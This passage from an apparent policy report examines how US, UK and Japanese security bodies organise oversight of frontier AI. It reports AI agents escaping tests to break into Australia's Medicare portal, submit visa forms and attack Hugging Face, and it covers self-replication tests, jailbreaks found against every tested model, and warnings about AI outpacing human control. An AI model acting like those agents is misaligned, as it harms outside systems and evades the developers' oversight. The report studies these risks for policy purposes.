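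The deadline for the task force's report depends on when the 120 days began. Counted from Trump's announcement, they end on 1 February 2027. But *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) says they began on 15 October, when the task force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter. That would make the report due on 12 February. It must cover the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should be responsible for.

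The leaders divided up the work at the first meeting. The table draws on the White House's account and an interview Clayton gave the next day, as reported by NDTV and in CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*.

| Work | Who leads | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and response | Michael | Develop ways for AI companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks |
| Critical infrastructure | Kupor | Deal with risks to services such as banking and energy |
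| Law enforcement and responsibility | Ferguson | Coordinate the Justice Department, the FTC and other agencies |
| The accord | Clayton and Sean Cairncross, then National Cyber Director | Make sure companies carry out their promises |
| Risk study | David Sacks | Study cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control of models |

The White House asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology for the risk study. Sacks, who had pressed for a lighter policy in the spring, presumably leads it as the council's co-chair. Kupor's assignment is the oddest in the table, because CISA and the Treasury already had such work under the June executive order and both have more expertise in it than the personnel office does.

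### Enforcement under existing law

Trump did not say in his announcement what powers the task force would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). Clayton later said that the FTC or the Justice Department would act against any wrongdoing. The task force therefore relies on the powers of other agencies, and it discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) also reports that it is concentrating on current law.

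The Justice Department has also formed an AI task force. It wrote the founding memorandum on 13 October, two days before Clayton's group first met, and announced the task force on 5 November. According to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it organises the department's criminal and civil cases on AI, keeps offices from interfering with each other's investigations, and acts as the main contact for Clayton's group. Having a single contact in each department makes coordination easier. Two senior officials, Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, lead the task force, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

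Current law may still fit these incidents badly. The Justice Department's memorandum is about people who misuse AI, such as foreign spies, criminal organisations and fraudsters. American hacking law mostly punishes people who enter a system intentionally. When an agent gets out of a test, prosecutors may find nobody who meant to break in. Clayton says in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) that the developer is responsible even for what the agent did by itself: "If your product does that, you are responsible." The principle is reasonable, but a court or Congress would have to accept it before a company had to pay.

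### Why the task force wants reports of incidents

The clearest example of the problem involves Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An OpenAI agent entered its online portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the event.

Those 12 weeks contain two delays. For at least six weeks, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. Then, for between 10 and 40 days, OpenAI knew about a break-in at a foreign government's health system but had not told that government. A duty to report quickly would shorten only the second delay. To shorten the first, companies would have to watch their agents more closely during tests.

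Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website during testing between May and August, according to New York Times reporting cited by MeriTalk. Clayton said the administration had told Anthropic to help the affected organisations repair their systems, and he cited the case as a reason the task force was considering mandatory reporting.

Victims sometimes learn of an attack before the AI company involved does. According to OpenAI's technical report on the July attack, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. A system that relied only on AI companies would have learned of the attack four days later. At a meeting on 12 November, the task force therefore discussed how to get banks, power companies and similar businesses to report attacks and weaknesses without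 fear of legal consequences. Michael also described progress on national standards for AI developers' reports.

A power company might get legal protection for reporting an attack, but Clayton has promised to hold AI developers responsible rather than protect them. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". A developer that reports a break-in within a day gives evidence to a task force whose members include the head of the FTC, so its lawyers may well advise it to investigate for a few weeks first. Strict penalties for late reports could change that advice, as could a rule barring prosecutors from using a prompt report against the company that made it, but a purely voluntary system has neither.

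Some of this also depends on Congress. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects businesses that monitor their networks and share information about threats. Unless Congress renews it, the act will expire in December 2026, two months before the task force has to finish its report.

An American system would not automatically have helped Australia, because Michael's committee is designing ways for companies to notify the US government. Someone in Washington would still have to decide whom to call in Canberra and how much to reveal about an American company's model.

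### An intelligence chief who also coordinates policy

The Director of National Intelligence normally advises the president on foreign threats and leaves the choice of policy to others. Under the White House memorandum of June 2026, the director's office leads the work on foreign AI. Since October, Clayton, the current director, has also been preparing the government's policy on American AI.

Suppose Clayton's task force recommends light reporting rules because China is close behind and America cannot risk delays. His analysts then find that Chinese laboratories are a year behind instead of three months, which weakens their director's recommendation. Even if he does not suppress the finding, analysts who know what he has argued in public may phrase it more cautiously or check it for another month. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to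 STL.News. That risk depends partly on how far behind the others are, which his analysts have to assess.

Nobody has reported this happening. There are also good reasons for choosing Clayton. He can compare a company's account of an incident with secret intelligence about what foreign hackers were doing at the time. He does not run a department that buys AI or sells licences, whereas Michael's Pentagon was in an open dispute with Anthropic. His years as a financial regulator and federal prosecutor also suit a task force that has to get companies to disclose their failures. Gold found that people in Washington rated him mostly favourably after his first two weeks.

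A company may still hesitate to describe its model's weaknesses to the man who oversees the intelligence agencies, since the NSA was reportedly already using Mythos for cyberattacks. The other main route for reports is through Michael, a Pentagon official. Companies might find it easier to admit a problem to CAISI because it is a civilian body.

After Trump removed Cairncross in November, Clayton also stood in as National Cyber Director, so he held both posts whose holders were supposed to lead the work on the accord. Rubio's two posts create a similar problem. A simple safeguard would be for a senior analyst to present the intelligence on foreign AI directly to Trump and the other leaders, without needing Clayton's approval. Britain's separate Joint Intelligence Organisation is a stronger safeguard.

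### How the task force differs from the council

Clayton convenes the task force. Its leaders do not include Rubio or anyone from Commerce, although Commerce works on export controls and model testing. The council's committees, by contrast, give every cabinet secretary who belongs to them a formal chance to object. Commerce may be consulted informally, but officials who need an invitation can be overlooked, as the departments were when Commerce restricted Fable 5 in June.

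The task force can draw on the science advisers' study and any help Clayton requests from the intelligence agencies for technical judgement. This is probably more expertise than the council's reduced staff can offer. The task force may not use CAISI, whose staff test models every week, because accounts of the October and November meetings mention no role for it.

The risk study covers "model control and accountability", which could include the danger that people lose control of more capable systems. None of its three areas addresses when such systems might arrive. At the pace METR has measured, a recommendation based on October's models could be out of date by the time Trump reads it. He could avoid this by asking for recommendations that take effect when models reach a certain level of capability.

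Trump makes the final decision in both systems, but it is unclear who would prepare that decision in an emergency. If an agent shut down part of the power grid, Rubio could call the Principals Committee, Clayton could call the task force, and Wiles could gather a small group. Each group would include different people. The task force is also too new for anyone to know whether it records dissent and follows up on decisions, as the council's committees are supposed to do.

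Congress can question Clayton more easily than it can question Rubio's staff, because the Senate confirmed him and intelligence directors regularly testify. Democrats won control of Congress in November, and Engadget expects them to investigate the technology companies. The new members take their seats in early January, about a month before the task force's report is due to Trump, who can keep it private.

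### The incident channel and dialogue with China

At their summit in Washington in September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also planned a continuing dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders agreed on the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement called the talks an AI dialogue.

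The channel could be useful if an American AI agent broke into a hospital network in Shanghai. Chinese officials might mistake this for an NSA attack, and a quick call from Washington could stop them retaliating. Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports.

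But Washington can warn Beijing only about what it knows. If a company takes 12 weeks to tell anyone, as OpenAI did with Medicare, warnings sent through the channel will be out of date. The diplomacy therefore depends on the domestic reporting rules that Michael is writing.

Bessent has been the main American official to explain the talks in public, which suggests that the Treasury leads them. Vinh Nguyen, the former NSA official, listed the dialogue among his priorities for Clayton's task force, according to Daws, but others prepared the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. Two days before that meeting, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). An alert is of little use if the person who receives it does not know whether to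 pass it to a minister, and the two sides need to agree on which incidents are serious enough to report.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to the state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims a firmer result in its title, but other accounts do not support it. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China promised greater cooperation on AI and that the leaders announced no major breakthrough.

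The leaders exchanged views by the deadline, but there is no public confirmation that officials held a working session on AI. On trade, by contrast, China's Commerce Ministry announced that the two countries' new Board of Trade had met by video on 13 November and that a working group on agriculture would follow, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

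Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. The Treasury and the State Department had helped draft the latest chip restrictions, so Bessent arrived in Shenzhen representing both the dialogue with China and the pressure on it. The two policies can be consistent, because rivals need a warning system more than friends do. But China threatened countermeasures, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new curbs would test the improvement in relations. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

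## The United Kingdom's council and its AI Security Institute

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, after the Miami summit, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants members to sign an AI safety agreement. He relies for technical advice on the AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023 to test frontier models. Its American counterpart, CAISI, receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the institute's budget, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). But the most advanced models come from American companies. The parliamentary committee that oversees national security has also struggled to find out which British departments are responsible for what.

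### From a test to a decision

The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it answers to the science secretary, whereas the National Security Adviser works for the prime minister. The institute's scientists find out what a model can do, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation assesses whether a hostile state is likely to use such a model against Britain. The National Security Secretariat brings the evidence together for the council, where the prime minister and other ministers discuss it. A lead department then carries out their decisions.

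If the institute found that an unreleased model could shut down the pumps of a typical water company, the intelligence assessors would estimate which states or criminal groups could soon have something similar. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, would advise on what the companies could repair in time. The environment department, which is responsible for water, would have to get them to do it. Someone in the secretariat would have to notice that these pieces of work are connected, and someone would have to check a few months later that the pumps were safer.

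Darren Jones described the upper part of this system to Parliament in January 2026, when he was Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, the minister who coordinates the government from the Cabinet Office. In the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *Oral evidence* (2026), he says that the cabinet has ultimate responsibility, the council discusses strategy and a group of officials handles implementation. Matthew Collins, a deputy national security adviser, estimated that the council met about once a month. Jones chaired its sub-committee on resilience, which deals with the country's ability to withstand emergencies. The Cabinet Office (2025) clarified in a letter to Parliament that the National Security Adviser also chairs some meetings.

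The secretariat also has some influence over spending. Departments used to bid to the Treasury separately for their security projects, so nobody compared them. When Jones was the Treasury minister in charge of spending, he asked the secretariat to coordinate a joint bid for the 2025 spending review, and the council discussed which projects should come first. Helping to set budgets makes the secretariat harder for departments to ignore. But the budget cycle is slow. The next review is due in 2027 and will set day-to-day budgets from 2029–30, and nobody can say now what the institute will need to test by then.

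A finding can also reach the prime minister much more directly. In December 2025 Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, according to the UK government. An adviser who knows the test results first-hand saves time and can explain what they mean. But the prime minister may then form a view before the intelligence assessors or the lead departments can question the evidence, so someone still has to send the findings to the secretariat.

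### What the institute has measured

The AI Security Institute has tested frontier models since November 2023 and had evaluated more than 30 by the end of 2025, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025, was its first public analysis of the trends. The report makes no policy recommendations, which leaves the decisions to ministers. The first two results below come from the science department (DSIT)'s *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, and the third comes from Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

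| Test | Success rate about two years earlier | Success rate in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks at apprentice level | Under 9% | About 50% |
| Software tasks that take a person an hour | Under 5% | Over 40% |
| Tests of abilities needed for self-replication | Under 5% | Over 60% |

Self-replication means a model copies itself to other computers and keeps running there. It matters for control because a developer cannot switch off copies it does not know about. The institute tested the necessary steps in controlled environments and thought models were unlikely to succeed outside them, since they struggled to gain and keep access to new computers. It had no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously.

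The institute also tested how far models help people with no scientific training. Novices with a model were almost five times as likely to write a workable laboratory protocol for recreating a virus as novices with only the internet. Developers' safeguards had also improved. The institute's testers needed several hours to find a general way round one model's safety rules, compared with minutes for an earlier generation, but they found a way round every system they tested.

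The pace of improvement is probably the most useful result for a council. The report estimated that the length of some cyber tasks that models could complete on their own was doubling every eight months. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the institute had cut this estimate to under five months by February 2026, and that it found the strongest models released since then were improving even faster. Over a year, the tasks become nearly three times as long if their length doubles every eight months, and more than five times as long if it doubles every five.

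In October 2026 the heads of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, Britain's three main intelligence agencies, briefed the cabinet on how hostile states, terrorists and lone extremists might use AI. According to Okaz's *الاستخبارات البريطانية*, which relays a report in The Times, the head of MI5 told ministers that nothing deserved their attention more. One minister compared the situation to the early weeks of Covid and to the months before the financial crisis of 2008, when governments had warnings and did too little. The briefing was part of a review the agencies hold about once a year, not a response to an imminent attack. The institute's figures suggest that AI needs reviewing more often than that, even if once a year is enough for most other subjects.

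### Action after Mythos

The government reacted quickly to Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking abilities the institute tested in April 2026. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that the institute had found the model did better with more computing power, which suggested further gains. On 15 April, eight days after Anthropic announced the model, the science secretary, Liz Kendall, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, wrote to British businesses. In *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), they warned that new models could do work that had previously required rare expertise, and asked company boards to take charge of cybersecurity themselves.

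A week later Jarvis invited AI companies to help build automated defences for the country's most critical networks. According to the Cabinet Office's *Call to action for AI companies to work with UK Government*, he also promised £90 million for smaller businesses' defences and asked companies to sign a voluntary pledge. Signatories had to make cybersecurity a board responsibility, join a free warning service, and require a government-backed security certificate from their suppliers.

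The longer-term plan has been slower. In January Jarvis told MPs that the government would publish a refreshed National Cyber Action Plan in the spring. In April the government promised it for the summer. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* gives the latest date, 9 December. The change of prime minister in July may explain part of the delay, and a plan written before Mythos might have needed rewriting anyway. But the April letter needed two ministers' signatures, while the plan affects many departments and their budgets. The delays suggest that good evidence from the institute does not speed up the rest of the government very much.

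### Testing models that America controls

The institute can test only the models it has access to. When American export controls led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models in June 2026, the institute presumably lost access to them too.

In October the institute was "once again" testing major American models before their release, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. The wording suggests an interruption, which the American restrictions may partly explain. The new evaluations followed work with AI developers and the US government, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). British access therefore seems to depend on the consent of both the companies and the US government, even with the institute's larger budget.

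Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, discussed this dependence in a speech on 12 October. He said other countries were developing much of the technology that would shape Britain's economy, public services and security, and called this "a question of national security, also a question of democratic power". He argued that if the British state could not control such technology, neither could the people it represented. He spoke of foreign technology in general, but the June restrictions had shown how suddenly a decision in Washington could affect British users.

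His department has not found an easy remedy. The government wants "sovereign capabilities", which roughly means technologies that Britain can use without another country's permission. Jones admitted in January that the government had no written definition of the term. He told MPs that Britain could not do everything itself, from making chips to selling finished products, and should concentrate on its strengths. Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, worried that the government was investing in frontier systems without securing the choke points, the parts of the supply chain that other countries cannot do without. A country that owns one of these has something to offer when it needs access to a foreign model.

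The institute may be useful in this way. Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other governments in a call that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, chaired in November, according to the UK government's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026). AI companies also benefit from tests by people with security clearance and knowledge of real attacks. But a company can release its model without a British test, and the institute cannot test a model that the company or the US government withholds.

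British ministers have avoided treating the United States as a risk. In the January hearing the Liberal Democrat MP Mike Martin asked Jones three times whether Britain was reducing its exposure to American decisions. Jones said he did not accept the premise but that Britain was doing more with its European allies. He was talking mostly about defence, where the two countries have treaties and have worked together for decades. Britain's access to AI models is newer and less firmly established.

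### The joint committee's criticisms

The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy has members from both Houses of Parliament, including Lord Sedwill, a former National Security Adviser. On 27 March 2026 it published a report on the government's June 2025 security strategy. The report is mostly about Russia, China, defence spending and domestic emergencies, but its third chapter covers the councils and departments that would also have to act on the AI Security Institute's findings.

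The committee's main complaint was that, apart from the security minister's role, it could not establish which departments had to deliver which parts of the strategy. It also doubted that the Cabinet Office checked their progress thoroughly enough. The committee's predecessor had similarly warned in 2023 that nobody held departments to account if they gave security a low priority. The defence company Thales likewise described "fragmented initiatives", and techUK, the technology industry's trade body, wanted the government to name a lead department for each aim.

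The committee had asked for a science minister to attend its hearing on 26 January, but the science department declined to send one, on the grounds that each department should answer for the technology in its own area. Jones and Jarvis took the questions instead. The Labour MP Emily Thornberry asked what the government had done about 1,300 Iranian bots that had posed as Scottish nationalists online. Jones apologised for not knowing the internal workings of the science department, which handles such cases. Kidron asked why the government's new cybersecurity bill left out whole sectors of the economy, and Jarvis replied that the science department had to account for its own bill.

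The department was right that a defence minister should answer for military AI, but the same reasoning supported sending a science minister, since the science department is responsible for both the bill and the AI Security Institute. Kendall later agreed to appear, but she and the committee could not find a date before it published its report.

The government replied in June, and the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy published the reply in full. The table lists the government's answers alongside the committee's requests.

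| Request in March 2026 | Reply in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Name the minister who must deliver each commitment in the strategy | The government has assigned lead and assisting departments internally |
| Make departments report at fixed times, for example to the National Security Adviser | Departments report periodically and must deal with any deficiencies |
| Give the committee an update every year | The government offers updates in public sessions, and in confidential ones where appropriate |
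| Make all the responsible ministers available for questions | Ministers should attend, but the government should be able to confirm which of them is best placed |
| Review how the government consults industry, civil society and the public | The government consulted a broad range of people on the strategy |

If the internal system works as described, it addresses much of the criticism about weak follow-up. But nobody outside the government can check whether it works that way, because the government did not publish the list of departments.

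The committee wrote again on 23 June to ask who was responsible for each part of the strategy. Jarvis (2026) replied on 25 August with two examples that few people would have doubted. The home secretary is responsible for making Britain a harder target, and the defence secretary for making the armed forces readier for war. He called sovereign capabilities "the purview of the whole government", because they could be digital, military or in energy. That leaves no single minister responsible for sovereign technology, which includes much of AI. The council "ultimately oversees" security policy as a whole.

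The House of Commons Defence Committee had suggested a more radical change, a minister for homeland security. Jones told the joint committee that technology, defence spending, election rules and the cyber defences of public services would not fit neatly into one department. This is a good argument against a large new ministry, because the government would have to either separate the AI Security Institute from the scientists and companies it works with or leave the institute out of the new ministry. But it is not a reason to avoid publishing a list of responsible ministers, which would require no reorganisation.

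The committee had also asked Britain to prepare with its European allies for a crisis in which the United States did not help. In the letter, written ten weeks after the American restrictions, Jarvis repeated that the United States was Britain's most important defence and security partner, but promised that the government would give priority to "sovereign AI solutions" when it buys technology. Jarvis also offered to discuss sovereign capabilities with the committee in private.

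### The council's agendas and the National Security Adviser

The committee has found it just as hard to learn what the council discusses. In April 2025 Pat McFadden, Jones's predecessor, told the committee that the council's agendas did not cover all of the government's security work. McFadden (2025) proposed that the National Security Adviser or a deputy write to the committee every quarter, summarising recent priorities and actions. Members would have to keep these summaries in strict confidence.

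Jones seemed unaware of this proposal at the January hearing. He said the committee was allowed to see the agenda headlines, as it had been when he was a member. Its chair, Matt Western, answered that this had not yet happened, and Jones promised to look into it.

Agendas would show how often ministers had discussed AI and whether they had done so before Mythos made it urgent. A quarterly summary could well contain more than a list of headlines, but it might leave this out because officials choose what goes into it. Even a confidential list would let the committee ask why a subject was missing.

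The government has good reason to keep the minutes secret, because ministers who must defend a decision together need to be able to argue freely beforehand. But it has applied this principle unevenly. Collins told the committee in public how often the council met. When a parliamentarian asked in April how many times the resilience sub-committee had met since July 2024, however, Jarvis (2026) replied in *National Security Council* that the government did not normally share such information.

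Jonathan Powell, who became National Security Adviser in November 2024, has not given evidence in public. PoliticsHome reports in *Government Says It's Not "Appropriate" For Committee To Scrutinise Security Adviser* that the committee had invited him three times and that every previous adviser had appeared before it. Powell is a special adviser, a political appointee. Jarvis (2026) writes in *Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy* that, by long practice, serving special advisers do not give public evidence to select committees. McFadden also cited the rules for officials' evidence, which let ministers decide who represents them.

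Powell met the committee privately in late 2025 and has offered to do so again. In private, he can speak more openly about intelligence and members can question him in detail, but they cannot quote his answers, so voters do not hear them. On AI, the prime minister answers publicly for the whole government and the science secretary for the institute, but Powell does not have to explain in public how he connects the institute's evidence to the rest of the government's work.

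### The institute's letter of November 2026

On 30 November the institute published a letter to Burnham on AI systems that help to build their successors. The letter's main judgement was that, on the current course, AI could improve faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The institute said it was "highly uncertain" about this, according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Inc. Russia (2026) reports that the institute thought progress could speed up substantially as early as 2027, and that it had no reliable evidence that existing safeguards would control much more powerful systems.

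The letter describes two dangers. One is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better one, which designs the next, so that changes that used to take years happen much faster. The other is that, even before AI research is fully automated, models could write more code and run more experiments than people can check. Companies would then have to let other models do the checking, and errors those models miss may affect the next generation of models.

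Much of the evidence comes from two American companies. At Anthropic, models under human supervision did most of the work on 26% of research tasks in August, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher now directs AI agents that do the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. These figures measure activity, and six times as much work does not necessarily produce six times as many discoveries. The institute acknowledged that the developers had produced many of the numbers. It also said that shortages of computing power and training data, and models' weakness at interpreting ambiguous results, could slow progress.

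The institute also pointed out that companies increasingly use their best models internally for months before releasing them, so tests shortly before release come late. It therefore plans to propose voluntary standards on monitoring advanced models, disclosing how far research is automated, and managing the risks.

Burnham discussed the letter on the day it appeared with MPs on the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the chairs of other committees. He said that systems able to improve themselves without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months". He had talked to the institute, and two days earlier he had asked Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind what they were seeing in their own research and how worried they were. The prime minister therefore heard the technical evidence almost directly and acted on it publicly within days.

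### The new cabinet committee and the attack on the benefits system

At the same hearing, Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. According to 10 Downing Street, the committee is meant to seize the opportunities of AI while managing the technology safely. It could involve the departments responsible for jobs and schools, which have little influence in the National Security Council. Like the council, it can make decisions that bind the whole government.

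But Britain now has two committees under the prime minister concerned with dangerous AI. The announcement does not explain how they will divide the work. Some overlap is harmless if the same secretariat serves both or their officials share papers. Otherwise, the institute's warnings might go to the AI committee while the intelligence agencies' warnings go to the council, and Burnham would have to combine them himself.

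An attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, had already tested the existing system in the last week of November, forcing some of the department's services offline. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested the use of AI tools, but investigators had not yet identified the attackers. ITPro reports that the National Cyber Security Centre learned of more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, although some of that rise may come from better reporting.

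Burnham ordered an urgent investigation and asked the department for a review with lessons for the rest of government. He also asked the cabinet secretary, the most senior civil servant, to have every department's cyber defences reviewed. Downing Street's account mentions no meeting of the National Security Council or of the crisis committee, COBR, though either may have met without publicity. The government already knew of serious weaknesses. Okaz, again citing The Times, reports that tests over the summer had found 407 of them in nine government bodies. One of these weaknesses would have let an attacker change the code of a major digital service.

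The main legislation is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was in the House of Lords in October. It covers services such as energy, health, transport and drinking water, and adds data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computers. Organisations covered by the bill would have to report serious attacks to their regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre within 24 hours and send a full report within 72 hours. Government departments are not covered. After the attack the government promised an amendment, but it commits ministers only to reviewing whether the new rules should apply to public services.

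The bill also does little about AI developers. In October Narayan promised to prepare for serious incidents involving autonomous AI and to look at how organisations could report them, including near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI and society, said that his announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added that any duty to report might fall only on the victims. Under such a rule, a British hospital would have to report a break-in by an escaped AI agent, but the company that had been testing the agent would not. The rule could miss incidents like the Medicare break-in in Australia, which OpenAI knew about before the government did.

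The government added £500 million in its latest Budget, ahead of the next spending review, for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and local councils. The 2025 spending review had already provided £200 million.

Burnham also wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. Trump has rejected international guardrails for AI, so the United States, whose companies matter most, may not sign. Darren Jones, who had left the government by then, went further in September by calling for a new multinational treaty, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Burnham hopes to conclude the compact at the leaders' summit in November 2027, but conceded to MPs that the world has to move faster than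 that. The institute is due to publish proposals for international standards before the Miami summit.

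## Japan, Germany and China

In June 2026 Germany's National Security Council, then less than a year old, decided to set up an institute to test frontier models. The country's digital minister named the British AI Security Institute as an example to follow. Japan had brought technology into its council in 2020 by adding a permanent economic unit to the secretariat. China's Communist Party created a science and technology commission in 2023 and placed it above the ministries. All three governments were first concerned with other problems, such as Chinese trade pressure, Russian sabotage or American export controls, and have since had to fit advanced AI into the bodies they built.

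### Japan's economic unit

Japan's council dates from 2013. Its four main members are the prime minister, the chief cabinet secretary and the foreign and defence ministers. Traditional security concerns dominated its work, according to The Japan Times (2020). The Atlantic Council writes that Japanese governments treated economics and security as separate subjects until the later years of Shinzo Abe's second term as prime minister, which ended in 2020.

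Japan had already had a warning in 2010. After it arrested the captain of a Chinese fishing boat near the Senkaku islands, which both countries claim, China cut off important exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. Pacific Forum (2025), an analysis of Japanese policy, notes that Beijing has increasingly used economic coercion since then.

A preparatory team of 10 officials started work in Japan's National Security Secretariat in 2019. The Japan Times (2019) gives the immediate reasons as alleged Chinese theft of technology and North Korean cyberattacks. None of the secretariat's six existing teams, three of which covered regions of the world, dealt with the economy. The new team became a full division on 1 April 2020.

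The division had 20 members by July 2021. A former official of the secretariat, writing in The Japan Journal, calls the division the "control tower" of economic security, responsible for planning policy and coordinating the rest of the government. Toshihiko Fujii, from the economy ministry, led it, and the finance ministry, the internal affairs ministry and others lent it senior officials. This resembles the American system of detailees.

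Pacific Forum reports that many ministries responded to the new division by setting up their own economic security offices. This probably helped the secretariat more than extra staff would have, because it now had a contact in each of those ministries who worked on economic security.

### The Economic Security Promotion Act

In November 2021 Fumio Kishida's government set up a ministerial council on economic security and an office to draft a law (Amano 2023, *Japan's Economic Statecraft*). The idea came from the previous government of Yoshihide Suga. Fujii headed both the drafting office and the secretariat's division, so the people who had coordinated the policy also drafted the bill. Parliament passed the four-part Economic Security Promotion Act in May 2022.

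| Part | What the government can do | Connection with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chains | Name critical products and subsidise companies that secure the supply | The list includes semiconductors and cloud computing |
| Infrastructure screening | Check important equipment before operators in sectors such as electricity, telecommunications and finance install it | Covers some of the software that runs these services |
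| Research | Fund work on advanced technologies and share confidential information with the researchers | AI is one of 20 fields that qualify |
| Secret patents | Keep a sensitive application secret, forbid the inventor to file it abroad, and pay compensation | Applies only to listed fields with military or similar uses |

Other parts of government, rather than the secretariat, run this work day to day. If an electricity company wants a foreign supplier's system in its control room, it must notify the economy ministry, which has 30 days to examine the plan and can extend this to four months. The ministry can recommend another supplier or extra safeguards, and can order the company to make the change if it refuses without good reason. The Patent Office picks out sensitive applications and passes them to the Cabinet Office, which decides whether to keep them secret. A minister for economic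 security answers to parliament for the policy as a whole.

The supply-chain part has been the most useful for AI so far. In April 2024 the economy ministry used it to promise five companies up to ¥72.5 billion for computers for developing AI, so that Japanese firms would rely less on computers rented from American companies. The infrastructure part is less suited to dealing with a model like Claude Mythos. It covers who supplies and maintains equipment. A power station with trustworthy suppliers can still be in danger if attackers obtain a much better tool for finding flaws in its software, and nobody has to notify a ministry when that happens.

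### Who handles AI in Tokyo

A separate body handles general AI policy in Japan. Parliament passed an AI law in May 2025, under which the prime minister leads a headquarters that includes every minister. The headquarters wrote a basic plan for AI, which the cabinet approved that December. The law is mainly meant to promote AI, and it sets no penalties for developers.

The government founded the Japanese AI Safety Institute in February 2024, before it set up the headquarters. The institute belongs to the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. It writes guidance on how to evaluate models and attack them in tests, but it cannot stop a company from releasing a model.

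The secretariat deals with foreign threats, technology leaks and dependence on other countries, the headquarters sets the government's general direction on AI, and the institute supplies testing methods. The economy ministry issues the export licences through which Japan joined the American-led controls on chipmaking machines.

Most subjects fit this division easily. A test showing that a widely available model helps novices make a virus would be harder to assign, because it would be a security threat, a product safety problem and a question for the health ministry. The secretariat takes part in the institute's work along with several ministries, so it should at least hear about the result. The prime minister leads both the council and the AI headquarters and can settle any disagreement between them, but separate staffs would prepare the papers, and each could reasonably expect the other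 to act first.

### Doubts about the Japanese model

When the economic division began work, The Japan Times called it a smart move but warned that the job required imagination, foresight and mastery of the bureaucracy. Officials in both Tokyo and Washington find these hard to develop while handling their councils' daily business.

The government's answer is a think tank that should open in spring 2027 with up to 50 staff, some on loan from ministries and some from the private sector, according to a Jiji news agency report carried in Adnkronos' *Japan to Set Up 4-Div. Economic Security Think Tank* (2025). Its four divisions will work on information analysis, supply chains, technology management and risk assessment, and it will advise the government in liaison with the secretariat. Fifty people with no daily crises to handle would more than double the analytical capacity the division had in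 2021. But the plan dates from November 2025, before Mythos, and none of the four divisions is specifically for AI.

Japan's early start brought it influence abroad. The Japan Times (2024) credits Japan with leading the G7, the group of large industrial democracies, to its first joint statement on economic security, at Hiroshima in May 2023. Japan had already built an economic division and passed a law, so it could show the other members what economic security meant in practice.

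### Germany's new council

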